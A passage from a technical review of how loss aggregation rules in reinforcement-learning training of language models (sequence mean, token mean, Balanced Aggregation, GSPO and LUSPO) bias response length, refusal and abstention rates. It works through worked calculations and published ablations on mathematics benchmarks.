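$$p(1-p)\big[w_r(R_r-b) - w_a(R_a-b)\big]$$

The baseline $b$ cancels out of the expected gradient only when the weights are equal, as in the usual result that a baseline leaves that gradient unchanged.

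For a prompt where refusing earns 0.5 and answering earns 1, with no baseline, the bracket under sequence mean is $0.05 \times 0.5 - 0.0005 \times 1 = +0.0245$. The model learns to refuse more, although refusing earns half as much. Both responses get an upward push, but the refusal's is larger because each of its tokens has more weight.

Any baseline between the two rewards prevents this, because the better response then gets a positive advantage and the worse one a negative one. GRPO's group mean always lies between the highest and lowest rewards in the group, but a baseline taken from other prompts may not. Schwab describes FlashREINFORCE, a method from NVIDIA that samples one response per prompt, subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch, and averages the loss over the tokens of each response. If the batch mean is 0.4, both rewards in the example lie above it, and the bracket is $0.05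 \times 0.1 - 0.0005 \times 0.6 = +0.0047$, so the push is still in the wrong direction.

The error can also discourage refusing when refusing earns the higher reward. If refusing earns 0.5, answering earns 0 and the baseline is 0.6, the bracket is −0.0047. In general, training favours short responses when the baseline is too low for the prompt and long ones when it is too high. Schwab does not claim that FlashREINFORCE fails in practice, since the full method has other components, including filtering and an adaptive optimizer.

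### Correct, wrong or abstaining

Adding a third outcome can cause problems even with the right baseline. Suppose a model answers factual questions correctly 30% of the time and wrongly 60% of the time, and abstains on the remaining 10%. The reward is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Each outcome has its own logit, and a softmax converts the three logits into probabilities. Answers have 2,000 tokens and abstentions have 20.

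The mean reward is −0.3. The expected gradient on the logit of outcome $k$ is

$$p_k\Big(w_k A_k - \sum_j p_j w_j A_j\Big)$$

where $w_k$ is the per-token weight and $A_k$ is the advantage. For equal weights, the table uses 1/2,000 for every token.

| Outcome | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Gradient × 1,000, sequence mean | Gradient × 1,000, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.3 | +1 | +1.3 | −0.25 | +0.20 |
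| Wrong | 0.6 | −1 | −0.7 | −1.10 | −0.21 |
| Abstain | 0.1 | 0 | +0.3 | +1.35 | +0.02 |

Under sequence mean, the correct answer's logit falls by about 0.00025 per unit of learning rate, even though that answer has the highest reward. Reinforcing a sampled abstention also lowers the other logits through the softmax. Because the abstention's tokens weigh 100 times as much as the answer's, this reduction is larger than the increase that correct answers get from their own samples.

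Although the correct answer's logit falls on this first step, its probability still rises slightly because the wrong answer's logit falls further. With equal weights, correct answers receive 91% of the probability taken from wrong answers, but under sequence mean they receive only 35%. The rest goes to abstentions in each case. Expected reward rises either way, but for a step of the same size it rises only 40% as much under sequence mean.

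In this idealized model, the correct answer still becomes dominant eventually. The ratio of correct to wrong answers keeps rising, and once correct answers outnumber wrong ones, the mean reward is above zero and abstention has a negative advantage. By then abstention may have become the model's usual response, and that is when training with sequence mean is slowest to reverse direction.

The example also assumes that the model can shift probability from wrong answers to correct ones. If it can't, its only choice is whether to answer. An answer is then right one time in three and gets an average reward of −1/3, so abstaining is better. This is the two-outcome case again, and both rules push towards abstention. Sequence mean therefore does harm when the model could have learned to answer correctly, because it steers the model towards abstaining, which is an easier way to avoid the penalty.

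Dividing by length can lower expected reward when two responses earn the same reward but differ greatly in length. Schwab's example has three possible responses: a failure (10% probability, 100 steps), a short success (10%, 1 step) and a long success (80%, 100 steps). Dividing by length makes the short success more likely, mainly at the expense of the long one, and the probability of failure also rises. With these probabilities, expected reward falls once the two long responses are more than about 33 times as long as the short one.

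The same arithmetic applies to safety training. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request with a 2,000-token compliant answer 10% of the time, a bare 20-token refusal 10% of the time, and a 2,000-token refusal, including reasoning, the other 80%. If both kinds of refusal earn full reward, the length ratio is 100, and the first expected update under sequence mean makes compliance *more* likely, while the constant divisor would make it less likely.

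Schwab checked 1,176 combinations of probabilities for this three-outcome setup. None showed a reversal at length ratios up to 10, three did at a ratio of 20, and 156 (13%) did at a ratio of 100. These are fractions of a mathematical grid and don't measure how often real prompts fall in the affected region.

Training can end well despite a reversal at the start. Schwab also simulated a small decision process with paths of 1 to 150 steps, using 32 random seeds and a starting reward of 0.855. After 512 samples, reward had fallen by 0.004 in the run that divided by length and risen by 0.021 in the run that did not. After 8,192 samples, the run that divided by length was ahead, with a reward of 0.971 against 0.955. The one-step path earned full reward, so extra weight on short responses probably helped in the long run. The early drop and the later lead both remained when the learning rate was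 halved or doubled.

*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes training a model to list the objects in crowded images, a practical setting with more than two outcomes. A good response that lists about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, and one that stops early may be a tenth as long. The paper argues that early in training, when short responses more often have positive advantages, sequence mean pushes the model towards listing fewer objects, and it adopts the constant divisor for that reason.

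### Longer decisions, shared parameters and small groups

A real model may take several tokens to refuse, as in "I'm sorry, but I can't", and has no single logit for that decision. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) includes the lemma that, within one response, the gradients of a sentence's token log-probabilities add up to the gradient of the whole sentence's log-probability. Because all tokens in a response also share one weight and one advantage, an opening phrase behaves like a single action, and $p$ in the two-outcome formula becomes the probability that the model opens with a refusal. If a model reasons at length before it declines, the refusal and the answer are both long, so their weights are closer together.

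In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to Liu and colleagues' criticism of the length divisor. They argue that a longer response has a larger divisor but also more terms in the sum, so the effect of length on the loss is not obvious. This is true of a response's total loss, but the opening token appears only once, whatever the response's length. Their own theorem treats this first token as the trigger for a short or a long response. If two responses earn the same positive advantage and start out equally likely, the shorter one's first token generally gets the stronger reinforcement.

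Shared parameters are a more serious complication, because the tokens after the opening change the same network that decides whether to refuse. A 2,000-token answer could therefore alter that decision through its other 1,999 tokens. If the reward depends only on whether the model refused, these effects average out to zero under a constant divisor, because a quantity that is already fixed, multiplied by the gradient of the next token's log-probability, has an expected value of zero. Shen and colleagues use this identity to discard rewards that a model earned before taking an action. Once the model has started to answer, its reward is fixed, so the later tokens contribute only noise. Under sequence mean, the cancellation can fail if answers vary in length, because later tokens then affect the weight of the whole response.

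When the reward also depends on the quality of the answer, the later tokens carry information about how to answer well. Learning from them could, as a side effect, make the model more or less likely to refuse, and no general formula predicts which. There is also no general formula for how training on one prompt affects refusals on others. For example, training the model to refuse requests for malware may also make it refuse ordinary security questions more often.

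Small groups add noise to the two-outcome result without altering its direction. In a group of $G$ responses with $k$ refusals, GRPO without the standard-deviation division pushes the logit by

$$\frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,D\,\big[(1-p)w_r+p\,w_a\big]$$

when the weights are fixed. The bracket is the same in every group. Averaging over groups multiplies the earlier result by $1-1/G$, a factor that Schwab also derives for more general updates. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the part in front of the bracket to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the sign of $D$, so the original GRPO has the same asymmetry.

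If a model refuses 1% of the time and each group has 16 responses, about 85% of groups contain no refusal and so contribute nothing, whichever aggregation rule is used.

### Adam and clipping

Adam, on which AdamW is based, also largely cancels changes in the gradient's overall scale. If every prompt in a run had the 99% refusal rate from the earlier example, Adam would cancel much of the 50-fold slowdown. It cannot do so in a mixed batch, because the same parameters also receive gradients from other prompts, and the gradients from prompts that the model almost always refuses remain a small part of the total.

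Adam can also make a distorted direction worse. On its first step, it moves each parameter by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Suppose the three logits in the abstention example are the parameters, and Adam receives the expected gradients with a step of 0.1. Under sequence mean, the logits for correct and wrong answers both fall by 0.1 and the one for abstention rises by 0.1. The probability of a correct answer drops from 30% to 29.4%, whereas plain gradient descent would have raised it slightly. With equal weights, Adam raises it to 33.7%. The example shows that Adam can't be relied on to correct the distortion, but it doesn't predict what Adam will do in a real network, where a logit depends on millions of parameters.

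Two different operations are called clipping. The first limits the size of the whole gradient. Fan and colleagues use AdamW with a limit of 1.0, a common setting. At that limit, clipping divides a batch gradient with a norm of 5 by 5. This does not change the direction of that batch's update, but a few large gradients from long answers can shrink the push on every refusal in the same batch.

The other kind is PPO's limit on the probability ratio. With the usual setting of 0.2, a refusal's opening token that starts at 1% probability stops receiving a positive push once it reaches 1.2%, until the model generates new responses. Sequence mean may bring the token to that limit in fewer steps, but the extra weight has no further effect on it after that. This limits the advantage of short responses when developers take several updates from one batch.

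### When gradient share matters

Gradient share is a poor measure of which way a model will move, but it gives some indication of noise. He and colleagues sampled 128 responses to one mathematics problem from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and measured how far each response's gradient differed from the average in part of the last layer. The squared distance grew roughly in proportion to the response's length. This would follow if the gradients of different tokens were nearly perpendicular, as *Holder Policy Optimisation* (2026) assumes for long reasoning. A 2,000-token answer would then have a gradient about 10 times as large as a 20-token refusal's, and 100 times the variance.

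Under token mean or a constant divisor, most of the noise in a mixed batch therefore comes from long answers, so the expected push on the decision to refuse may be correct but hard to detect in any single update. He et al. prove, assuming fixed lengths, that sequence mean has the lowest noise relative to its expected gradient. For one refusal and one answer of the usual lengths, their formulas make token mean about five times as noisy as sequence mean. Adam responds to some of this noise by taking smaller steps, because its estimate of a gradient's size includes the random part. A team with small batches and few refusal prompts could reasonably choose sequence mean and accept some distortion in exchange for a steadier signal.

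Share is also more informative when more of a long response bears on the decision to refuse. A model partway through a risky answer can stop at any sentence and decline to continue, so each further sentence is another decision not to refuse. The exact gradient counts all of those decisions, so the long answer's larger share partly reflects its larger role in whether the model refuses. Token mean also unbalances the total weight of rewarded and punished tokens when rewarded and punished responses differ in length, an effect that Huang and colleagues call sign-length coupling.

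## When rewarded and punished responses differ in length

In most training batches, the responses with positive advantages (rewarded) and those with negative advantages (punished) differ in average length. On mathematics problems, wrong answers are usually longer. Fatemi and colleagues found this in all four models they measured on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged 3,518 tokens when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. With refusals, either group can be the shorter one, because a 20-token refusal is rewarded on a harmful request and punished on a harmless one. Critics have argued that sequence mean and token mean both handle such gaps badly.

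### The argument against sequence mean

Liu and colleagues start their argument for Dr. GRPO from the coefficient on a single token. On the first update from a batch, sequence mean multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by $A_i/(N T_i)$. Suppose a model gets a problem right half the time, so that right answers have an advantage of +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5, and both kinds come in a short version of 500 tokens and a long version of 2,000. Leaving out the factor $1/N$, the coefficient on each token of a right answer is +0.001 in the short version and +0.00025 in the long one. For wrong answers, the coefficients are −0.001 and −0.00025. Per token, training therefore reinforces short right answers four times as strongly as long ones, and suppresses short wrong answers four times as strongly as long ones. As a result, right answers should get shorter and wrong answers longer.

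Whether responses become longer overall depends on how often the model is right. The table gives the first expected change in probability under sequence mean for an idealized model that chooses among the four outcomes using one logit for each. Short and long versions start equally likely.

| Outcome | Change × 100,000, model right 20% of the time | Change × 100,000, model right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
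| Short, right | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Long, right | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| Short, wrong | −4.0 | −2.2 |
| Long, wrong | +0.8 | −1.0 |

When the model is usually wrong, long wrong answers become more likely even though training punishes them, because they gain some of the probability that short wrong answers lose. When the model is usually right, long right answers become less likely even though training rewards them. Long responses gain probability in the first case and lose it in the second, and the two effects cancel at 50% accuracy. With equal weights on all tokens, short and long versions change by the same amount at any accuracy.

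Two papers describe the same dependence in words. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that a hard training set makes responses longer until the model can solve most of the questions. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* adds that high accuracy makes responses shorter.

To test their argument, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer as the reward rose in both runs, but only the GRPO responses kept growing after the reward began to level off. On five benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter than the GRPO model's, and its accuracy was comparable. A Llama model with extra mathematics pretraining showed the same contrast in length. The paper reports these lengths only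 in plots. Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the length divisor.

The paper does tabulate lengths for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large model that DeepSeek trained with GRPO, and for the base model it started from:

| Average length in characters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |

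Right and wrong answers both grew about eightfold in length, and wrong answers stayed about 1.7 times as long. The length bias can't explain why right answers grew, since it should have made them shorter. Liu and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are longer because they tend to come from harder questions, which need more reasoning.

Smaller measurements fit the argument better. *R²PO* (2026) compared an early GRPO checkpoint with a later one on 100 grade-school problems. Right answers stayed at 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. With so few problems, the 14-token increase could be due to chance. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers were much longer than right ones during training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with sequence mean.

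### Training on only one side

If punished responses cause the growth in length, leaving them out of training should stop it. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL in Name Only?* on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by combining three or four others. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a simplified version of GRPO that raises the probability of right responses, lowers the probability of wrong ones, or does both.

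After training on both right and wrong responses, the model's wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, as they did under ordinary GRPO. With training on right responses alone, right and wrong answers stayed at similar lengths. Harder puzzles probably make up more of the remaining errors as a model improves, but this should have affected both runs, so training on the punished responses seems to have caused the change in length. The paper attributes the change to the length divisor, but it reports no run without one.

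The model trained only on wrong responses reached 76% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, about the same as the other variants, but scored zero on Countdown.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, ran one-sided training with and without the divisor. They calculated advantages for the whole group as usual, then removed all the rewarded or all the punished responses before the update. They measured length indirectly, by testing each model with limits of 32,768 and 8,192 tokens. A larger fall in accuracy at the lower limit suggests that more of the model's answers were too long to fit. The table gives the fall, in percentage points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

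| Responses used in training | GRPO, AIME | GRPO, AMC | Dr. GRPO's version, AIME | Dr. GRPO's version, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only punished | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Only rewarded | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

Training on punished responses left the model more dependent on long answers than training on rewarded ones did, as predicted. The correction shrank the difference between the two rows by only about a fifth on AIME and less than a third on AMC, so in this experiment the divisor explains only a minor part of the difference between learning from failures and learning from successes. Before training, the lower limit lowered the model's score by about 10 points on each test, so all four runs reduced its dependence on long answers.

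Fatemi and colleagues offer an explanation that does not involve the divisor. Every finished response ends with an end token, and a negative advantage lowers that token's probability, so the model becomes more likely to keep writing at that point. This explanation leaves out the earlier tokens. Each of them was a choice not to stop, and the same negative advantage makes those choices less likely too.

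A simple model shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that at each token the model stops with probability $h$, which is set by a single logit $s$. The log-probability of a response of $T$ tokens then changes with $s$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log P(T)}{\partial s} = 1 - hT$$

The average response has $1/h$ tokens, and punishing a response of that length has no effect on stopping. Punishing a shorter response makes the model stop later, and punishing a longer one makes it stop sooner. If the average is 2,000 tokens, the rate is 0.75 for a response of 500 tokens and −2 for one of 6,000. With a constant divisor, punishing both responses makes the model stop sooner overall. Sequence mean divides each rate by the response's length, which gives 0.0015 and −0.00033, so punishing both makes the model stop later. Punishment can therefore lengthen responses under either rule, but this is more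 likely with sequence mean.

### Sign-length coupling under token mean

Token mean removes the $1/T_i$ factor, but the total weight of each side then depends on its average length. Huang and colleagues derive this for rewards of 0 and 1. If $k$ of the $G$ responses to a prompt are right, GRPO's advantages after the standard-deviation division are

$$A_+ = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_- = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

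Under sequence mean every response has a weight of $1/G$. The $k$ right responses contribute a total of $k A_+/G = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, and the wrong ones contribute the same amount with a minus sign, so the two sides balance. Token mean also multiplies each response by its length. The objective, which training tries to raise, becomes

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{\sum_j T_j}\Big(\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+ - \bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-\Big)$$

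Here $\bar T_+$ and $\bar T_-$ are the average lengths of right (rewarded) and wrong (punished) responses, and $\bar\delta_+$ and $\bar\delta_-$ are the averages of the probability ratio, after clipping, over the tokens in each group. If eight right responses average 1,000 tokens and eight wrong ones average 1,500, the wrong responses have 1.5 times the weight of the right ones.

The imbalance shows up in the loss. Before the first update from a batch, every ratio is 1, so in this example the token-mean loss is

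$$\frac{8 \times (1{,}500 - 1{,}000)}{20{,}000} = 0.2$$

while the sequence-mean loss is zero. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. The loss stayed well above zero under token mean and close to zero under sequence mean, which they take as confirmation of the bias. It does confirm that wrong answers were longer. But the 0.2 is there before training has changed anything, and a constant added to a loss has no effect on its gradient. A loss above zero is therefore not a sign that training is going wrong.

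Sign-length coupling is also not a bias in the sense of the previous section. Token mean points in the same direction as the policy gradient estimate, so the exact gradient has the same imbalance, and removing it moves the update away from that gradient. Removing it could still help in practice, because long responses contribute most of the noise in an update. When the punished responses are the long ones, noisy pushes away from sampled text dominate under token mean.

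### Balanced Aggregation

Huang and colleagues propose a compromise called Balanced Aggregation. It takes a token mean over the right responses to a prompt and another over the wrong ones, then combines them according to the number of responses on each side:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{BA}} = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{k\bar T_+}\sum_{i\in S_+}\sum_{t}\phi_{i,t} \;+\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{(G-k)\bar T_-}\sum_{i\in S_-}\sum_{t}\phi_{i,t}$$

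The sets $S_+$ and $S_-$ contain the right and wrong responses, and $\phi_{i,t}$ is the negative of one token's clipped loss. In a batch of $N$ responses, each token has a weight of $1/(N\bar T_+)$ if its response is right and $1/(N\bar T_-)$ if it is wrong. Once the advantages are included, the two sets have the same total weight, as under sequence mean. Within each set, every token counts equally, as under token mean.

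For graded rewards, the paper replaces the plain average length on each side with an average weighted by the size of each response's advantage.

When rewards are 0 or 1, Balanced Aggregation avoids the reversals that sequence mean can cause, as long as the average lengths of successes and failures each stay fairly steady from group to group. All successes then get one weight and all failures another, and Schwab ruled out reversals in that case.

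Huang and colleagues compared the three rules inside the DAPO recipe, keeping everything else the same. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a limit of 2,048 tokens and Qwen3-1.7B with a limit of 8,192. They trained each model on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k (about 17,000 problems) and Polaris (about 53,000). Every run lasted 500 steps, with 128 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, first at its peak during training and then at the last step.

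| Training data and model | Sequence mean | Token mean | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.8% → 34.5% | 36.0% → 33.6% | 36.3% → 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5% → 44.8% | 48.8% → 43.6% | 49.3% → 47.0% |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.1% → 31.7% | 35.4% → 32.9% | 34.2% → 33.2% |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 48.1% → 46.1% | 48.4% → 43.5% | 48.8% → 46.4% |

Balanced Aggregation had the highest peak accuracy in two of the four settings and the highest final accuracy in three. Its clearest advantage is stability, with accuracy falling from peak to last step by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 under sequence mean and 3.7 under token mean. Many of the other differences are smaller than a point, and the paper reports no spread across repeated runs. Balanced Aggregation also finished last of the three for Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris when measured by whether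 at least one of eight attempts is right, with 55.5% against 57.3% for sequence mean.

According to the paper, token mean should be the better of the two standard rules when response lengths vary widely but right and wrong answers have similar average lengths, because sequence mean would then underweight many useful long responses. Sequence mean should be better when lengths vary little overall but wrong answers are clearly longer. Measurements during training put Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the first category and Qwen3-1.7B in the second.

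The table allows eight comparisons, four at the peak and four at the last step, and the predicted rule does better in six of them. This is modest support for the prediction, because the results come from two models that also differ in size, pretraining and token limit.

### Why GSPO strengthens the length bias

GSPO, which uses one probability ratio for the whole response, keeps the $1/T_i$ factor of sequence mean. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* reports that GSPO's length bias is stronger in practice than GRPO's. Its experiments trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which takes images and text, on the science and diagram questions in ViRL39K, changing only the loss function between runs. Responses grew longer under GRPO and became much shorter under GSPO.

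The paper's explanation depends on clipping. In an ordinary GRPO step, rewarded responses push the model toward shorter responses and punished ones push it toward longer ones, and the two pressures roughly offset each other. GSPO clips whole responses, so many more tokens drop out of an update. In these runs, a rewarded response dropped out once its ratio had risen by 0.25%, and a punished one once its ratio had fallen by 0.2%, following a technique from DAPO that leaves more room for increases. According to the paper, more punished responses than rewarded ones therefore reach their limit, so the rewarded side dominates the gradient and responses get shorter. No run in the paper uses equal limits, so its experiments don't show how much of the collapse comes from the unequal limits.

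The proposed fix, LUSPO, multiplies each response's clipped term by its length. This cancels the $1/T_i$, so the weights are the same as with a constant divisor.

| Model | Response length, GSPO | Response length, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

For the image model, the average over six benchmarks was 44.0% with GRPO, 43.6% with GSPO and 45.6% with LUSPO.

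Removing the length divisor made responses longer here, but shorter in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The results are compatible because the divisor lengthens responses when punished ones dominate the update and shortens them when rewarded ones do. Adding DAPO's harder mathematics problems to the ViRL39K training data made responses grow under GSPO too, though they stayed shorter than under LUSPO.

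### Four cases with refusals and abstentions

None of these experiments counted refusals or abstentions, so the figures below are calculated. The first three cases use one group of 16 responses to a harmful request: four bare refusals of 20 tokens, four refusals with explanations of 200 tokens, and eight compliant answers of 2,000 tokens. Both kinds of refusal earn a reward of 1, and compliant answers earn 0. The table gives the weight of a token in each kind of response relative to a token in a compliant answer, and the rewarded responses' share of the group's total weight.

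| Rule | Token of a bare refusal | Token of an explained refusal | Share of the rewarded side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence mean | 100 | 10 | 50% |
| Token mean | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Balanced Aggregation | 18 | 18 | 50% |

When refusing is correct and rewarded, the first update under sequence mean in the idealized model with one logit per outcome makes bare refusals more likely and compliance less likely. It also makes explained refusals slightly less likely, even though they earn full reward. Under token mean or Balanced Aggregation, both kinds of refusal gain equally. A developer who uses sequence mean and wants explained refusals may therefore need to reward the explanation separately.

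If the same 16 responses answer a harmless request, the rewards are reversed, so refusals are punished and every change goes the other way. Sequence mean makes bare refusals much less likely but explained refusals slightly more likely, even though both are punished. This is the same effect that Liu and colleagues describe for long wrong answers. The model refuses less often, but a larger share of its remaining refusals are long. Token mean and Balanced Aggregation make both kinds less likely by the same amount.

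**A long answer punished beside a refusal.** In the harmful-request group, the compliant answers have 95% of the weight under token mean. The loss starts at +0.90 for this group and at −0.90 for the harmless request, so the loss curve for a batch of safety prompts partly reflects the mix of prompts. As in the previous section, the imbalance adds noise without weakening the expected push towards refusing.

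Balanced Aggregation restores an even split by giving refusal tokens 18 times the weight of answer tokens. If every refusal had 20 tokens, the ratio would be 100 and the rule would match sequence mean, because the two differ only when lengths vary within the rewarded or the punished responses. Balanced Aggregation would then be as slow as sequence mean to correct a model that refuses almost every harmless request.

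When a short abstention is rewarded alongside long correct answers, the length difference is within the rewarded group, and Balanced Aggregation does not correct it. Suppose a model gives 16 responses to a factual question: two abstentions of 20 tokens each, and six correct and eight wrong answers, each 2,000 tokens long. Wrong answers earn a reward of 0 and the other responses earn 1. Together, the two abstentions get 12.5% of the total weight under sequence mean, 0.14% under token mean and 0.17% under Balanced Aggregation.

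Graded rewards give a similar result. Suppose correct answers earn +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1, and a group has four correct answers, two abstentions and ten wrong answers. The mean reward is −0.375, so abstentions have a positive advantage. Multiplying each response's weight by its advantage gives abstentions 0.14% of the total for responses with positive advantage, compared with 12% under sequence mean.

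Despite this small share, the model still learns to abstain. For the first group in the idealized model, about 13% of the probability that wrong answers lose under Balanced Aggregation goes to abstentions, and the rest goes to correct answers. Under sequence mean, all of it goes to abstentions, and correct answers also become slightly less likely, even though they earn the same reward as abstentions.

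## Ablations of the aggregation rule on reasoning tasks

Researchers usually measure the effect of an aggregation rule by training models on mathematics problems with checkable answers under different rules and comparing their accuracy. *DAPO*, which started the debate over token-level losses, trained Qwen2.5-32B with plain GRPO and then added one technique at a time. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts at each of its 30 problems.

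| Recipe | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + leaving overlong responses out of the loss | 36% |
| + a higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41% |
| + token-level loss | 42% |
| + replacing prompts whose responses all earn the same reward | 50% |

The token-level loss added one point, the smallest gain in the table. Sampling variation alone could give a standard error of up to 1.6 points with 960 answers, so the result is compatible with no effect on accuracy. The developers kept the change because they found it made training more stable and made answer length grow in a healthier way.

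The order of the steps may also have hidden part of the effect of changing the loss. Overlong responses were a large part of the developers' case against sequence mean, and two earlier steps had already dealt with them.

### Sequence mean and token mean on base models

Three later papers changed the aggregation rule and kept the rest of the training recipe fixed. *λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 base model (pretrained but not trained to follow instructions) on 8,523 problems and averaged accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a GSPO-style ratio for the whole response and tested it on seven benchmarks. The third paper, by He and colleagues, trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics and the number puzzle Countdown, using the same advantage formula with every rule.

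| Study | Model and task | Token limit | Sequence mean | Token mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | 1.5B, mathematics | 2,048 | 35.9% | 36.5% |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | 3B, mathematics | 2,048 | 42.8% | 42.6% |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | 7B, mathematics | 2,048 | 51.8% | 51.9% |
| Lin and colleagues | 7B, mathematics | 8,192 | 31.3% | 32.2% |
| He and colleagues | 3B, mathematics | 3,072 | 50.9% | 50.5% |
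| He and colleagues | 3B, mathematics | 8,192 | 50.8% | 50.6% |
| He and colleagues | 7B, mathematics | 3,072 | 57.3% | 57.8% |
| He and colleagues | 3B, Countdown | 3,072 | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| He and colleagues | 3B, Countdown | 8,192 | 87.4% | 84.1% |
| He and colleagues | 7B, Countdown | 3,072 | 82.7% | 80.4% |

On mathematics, the two rules are never more than a point apart, and neither is consistently better. Differences this small are hard to tell from chance. When Lin and colleagues repeated their baseline with a second random seed, its average after 72 steps changed by 0.55 points.

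Comparing token mean with the constant divisor also helps indicate how noisy the results are. The two rules' gradients are parallel for any given batch, so they should produce similar models, but He and colleagues found token mean ahead by 1.4 to 2.2 points on Countdown. Differences in overall step size may explain some of that gap, and chance may explain the rest.

Sequence mean leads more consistently on Countdown, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. On this puzzle, models often wrote until they hit the token limit, and these very long responses dominated the gradient under the other rules. With token mean and the constant divisor, the randomness of the model's token choices tended to spike, often just as accuracy dropped. This fits the earlier finding that a response's gradient noise grows with its length.

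This literature includes little on code beyond one coding benchmark in Huang and colleagues' tests. Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and code together, but they used prompt mean throughout, so that run does not compare aggregation rules.

### Base models against instruction-tuned ones

The preferred rule may depend on the model's earlier training. In *Part I*, a study of common reinforcement-learning techniques, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind Dr. GRPO, compared the rules on Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B is the same model after further training to follow instructions and reason. They trained on sets of 5,000 mathematics problems of varying difficulty, sampled eight responses to each of 128 prompts per batch, and capped responses at about 8,000 tokens.

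On the base model, token mean learned faster and reached higher accuracy, most clearly on hard problems. On the instruction-tuned model, sequence mean learned faster and reached higher final accuracy in most settings. The paper shows these results only as curves. It suggests that the instruction-tuned model already reasons reliably, and that giving every token equal weight is therefore unnecessary or even harmful, but it does not test this explanation.

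The result for the instruction-tuned model is the weaker of the two. Reinforcement learning improved such models by only about 2 points in the study's baseline runs, which leaves little room for one rule to outperform another. The instruction-tuned model also wrote longer responses than the other version from the start, which could account for some of the reversal.

The base model result doesn't fit well with the table above, where all the models seem to have been base models and token mean was ahead in only four of the ten rows.

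### Ceilings and efficiency in larger runs

A single accuracy score can't show whether a rule raises the level a model eventually reaches or only gets it there sooner. Khatri and colleagues separate the two by fitting a curve to each run:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_\text{mid}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out problems after $C$ GPU-hours of training, $R_0$ is the share at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling on $R_C$. The run makes half of its total gain by $C_\text{mid}$ GPU-hours, and $B$ sets how steeply $R_C$ climbs.

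They chose prompt mean based on a comparison of three aggregation rules on an 8-billion-parameter model, with 48 prompts and 16 responses per prompt in each update. Prompt mean had the highest fitted ceiling, but the paper gives the ceilings only in a plot.

A second comparison started from the finished ScaleRL recipe and put back one older component at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Going back to sequence mean left the ceiling within 0.02 of ScaleRL's, the margin of error the researchers estimated from three repeats of the same recipe. ScaleRL was still slightly better overall than the altered versions, mainly in efficiency. The researchers therefore conclude that aggregation mostly affects how efficiently a model learns and has little effect on its ceiling.

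The longer comparison is better evidence about ceilings. The first runs lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the researchers usually left the first 1,500 out of the fit. On ScaleRL's fitted curve, with $A = 0.61$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_\text{mid} = 2{,}542$, a run has made 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours and 97% after 16,000, so estimating a ceiling from the shorter runs requires much more extrapolation. Training with the starting recipe also became unstable at about 3,500 GPU-hours, once more than 10% of responses were hitting the length limit.

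The longer comparison tested only a return to sequence mean. Whether prompt mean keeps any advantage over token mean at that scale remains open.

### A reward for brevity alone

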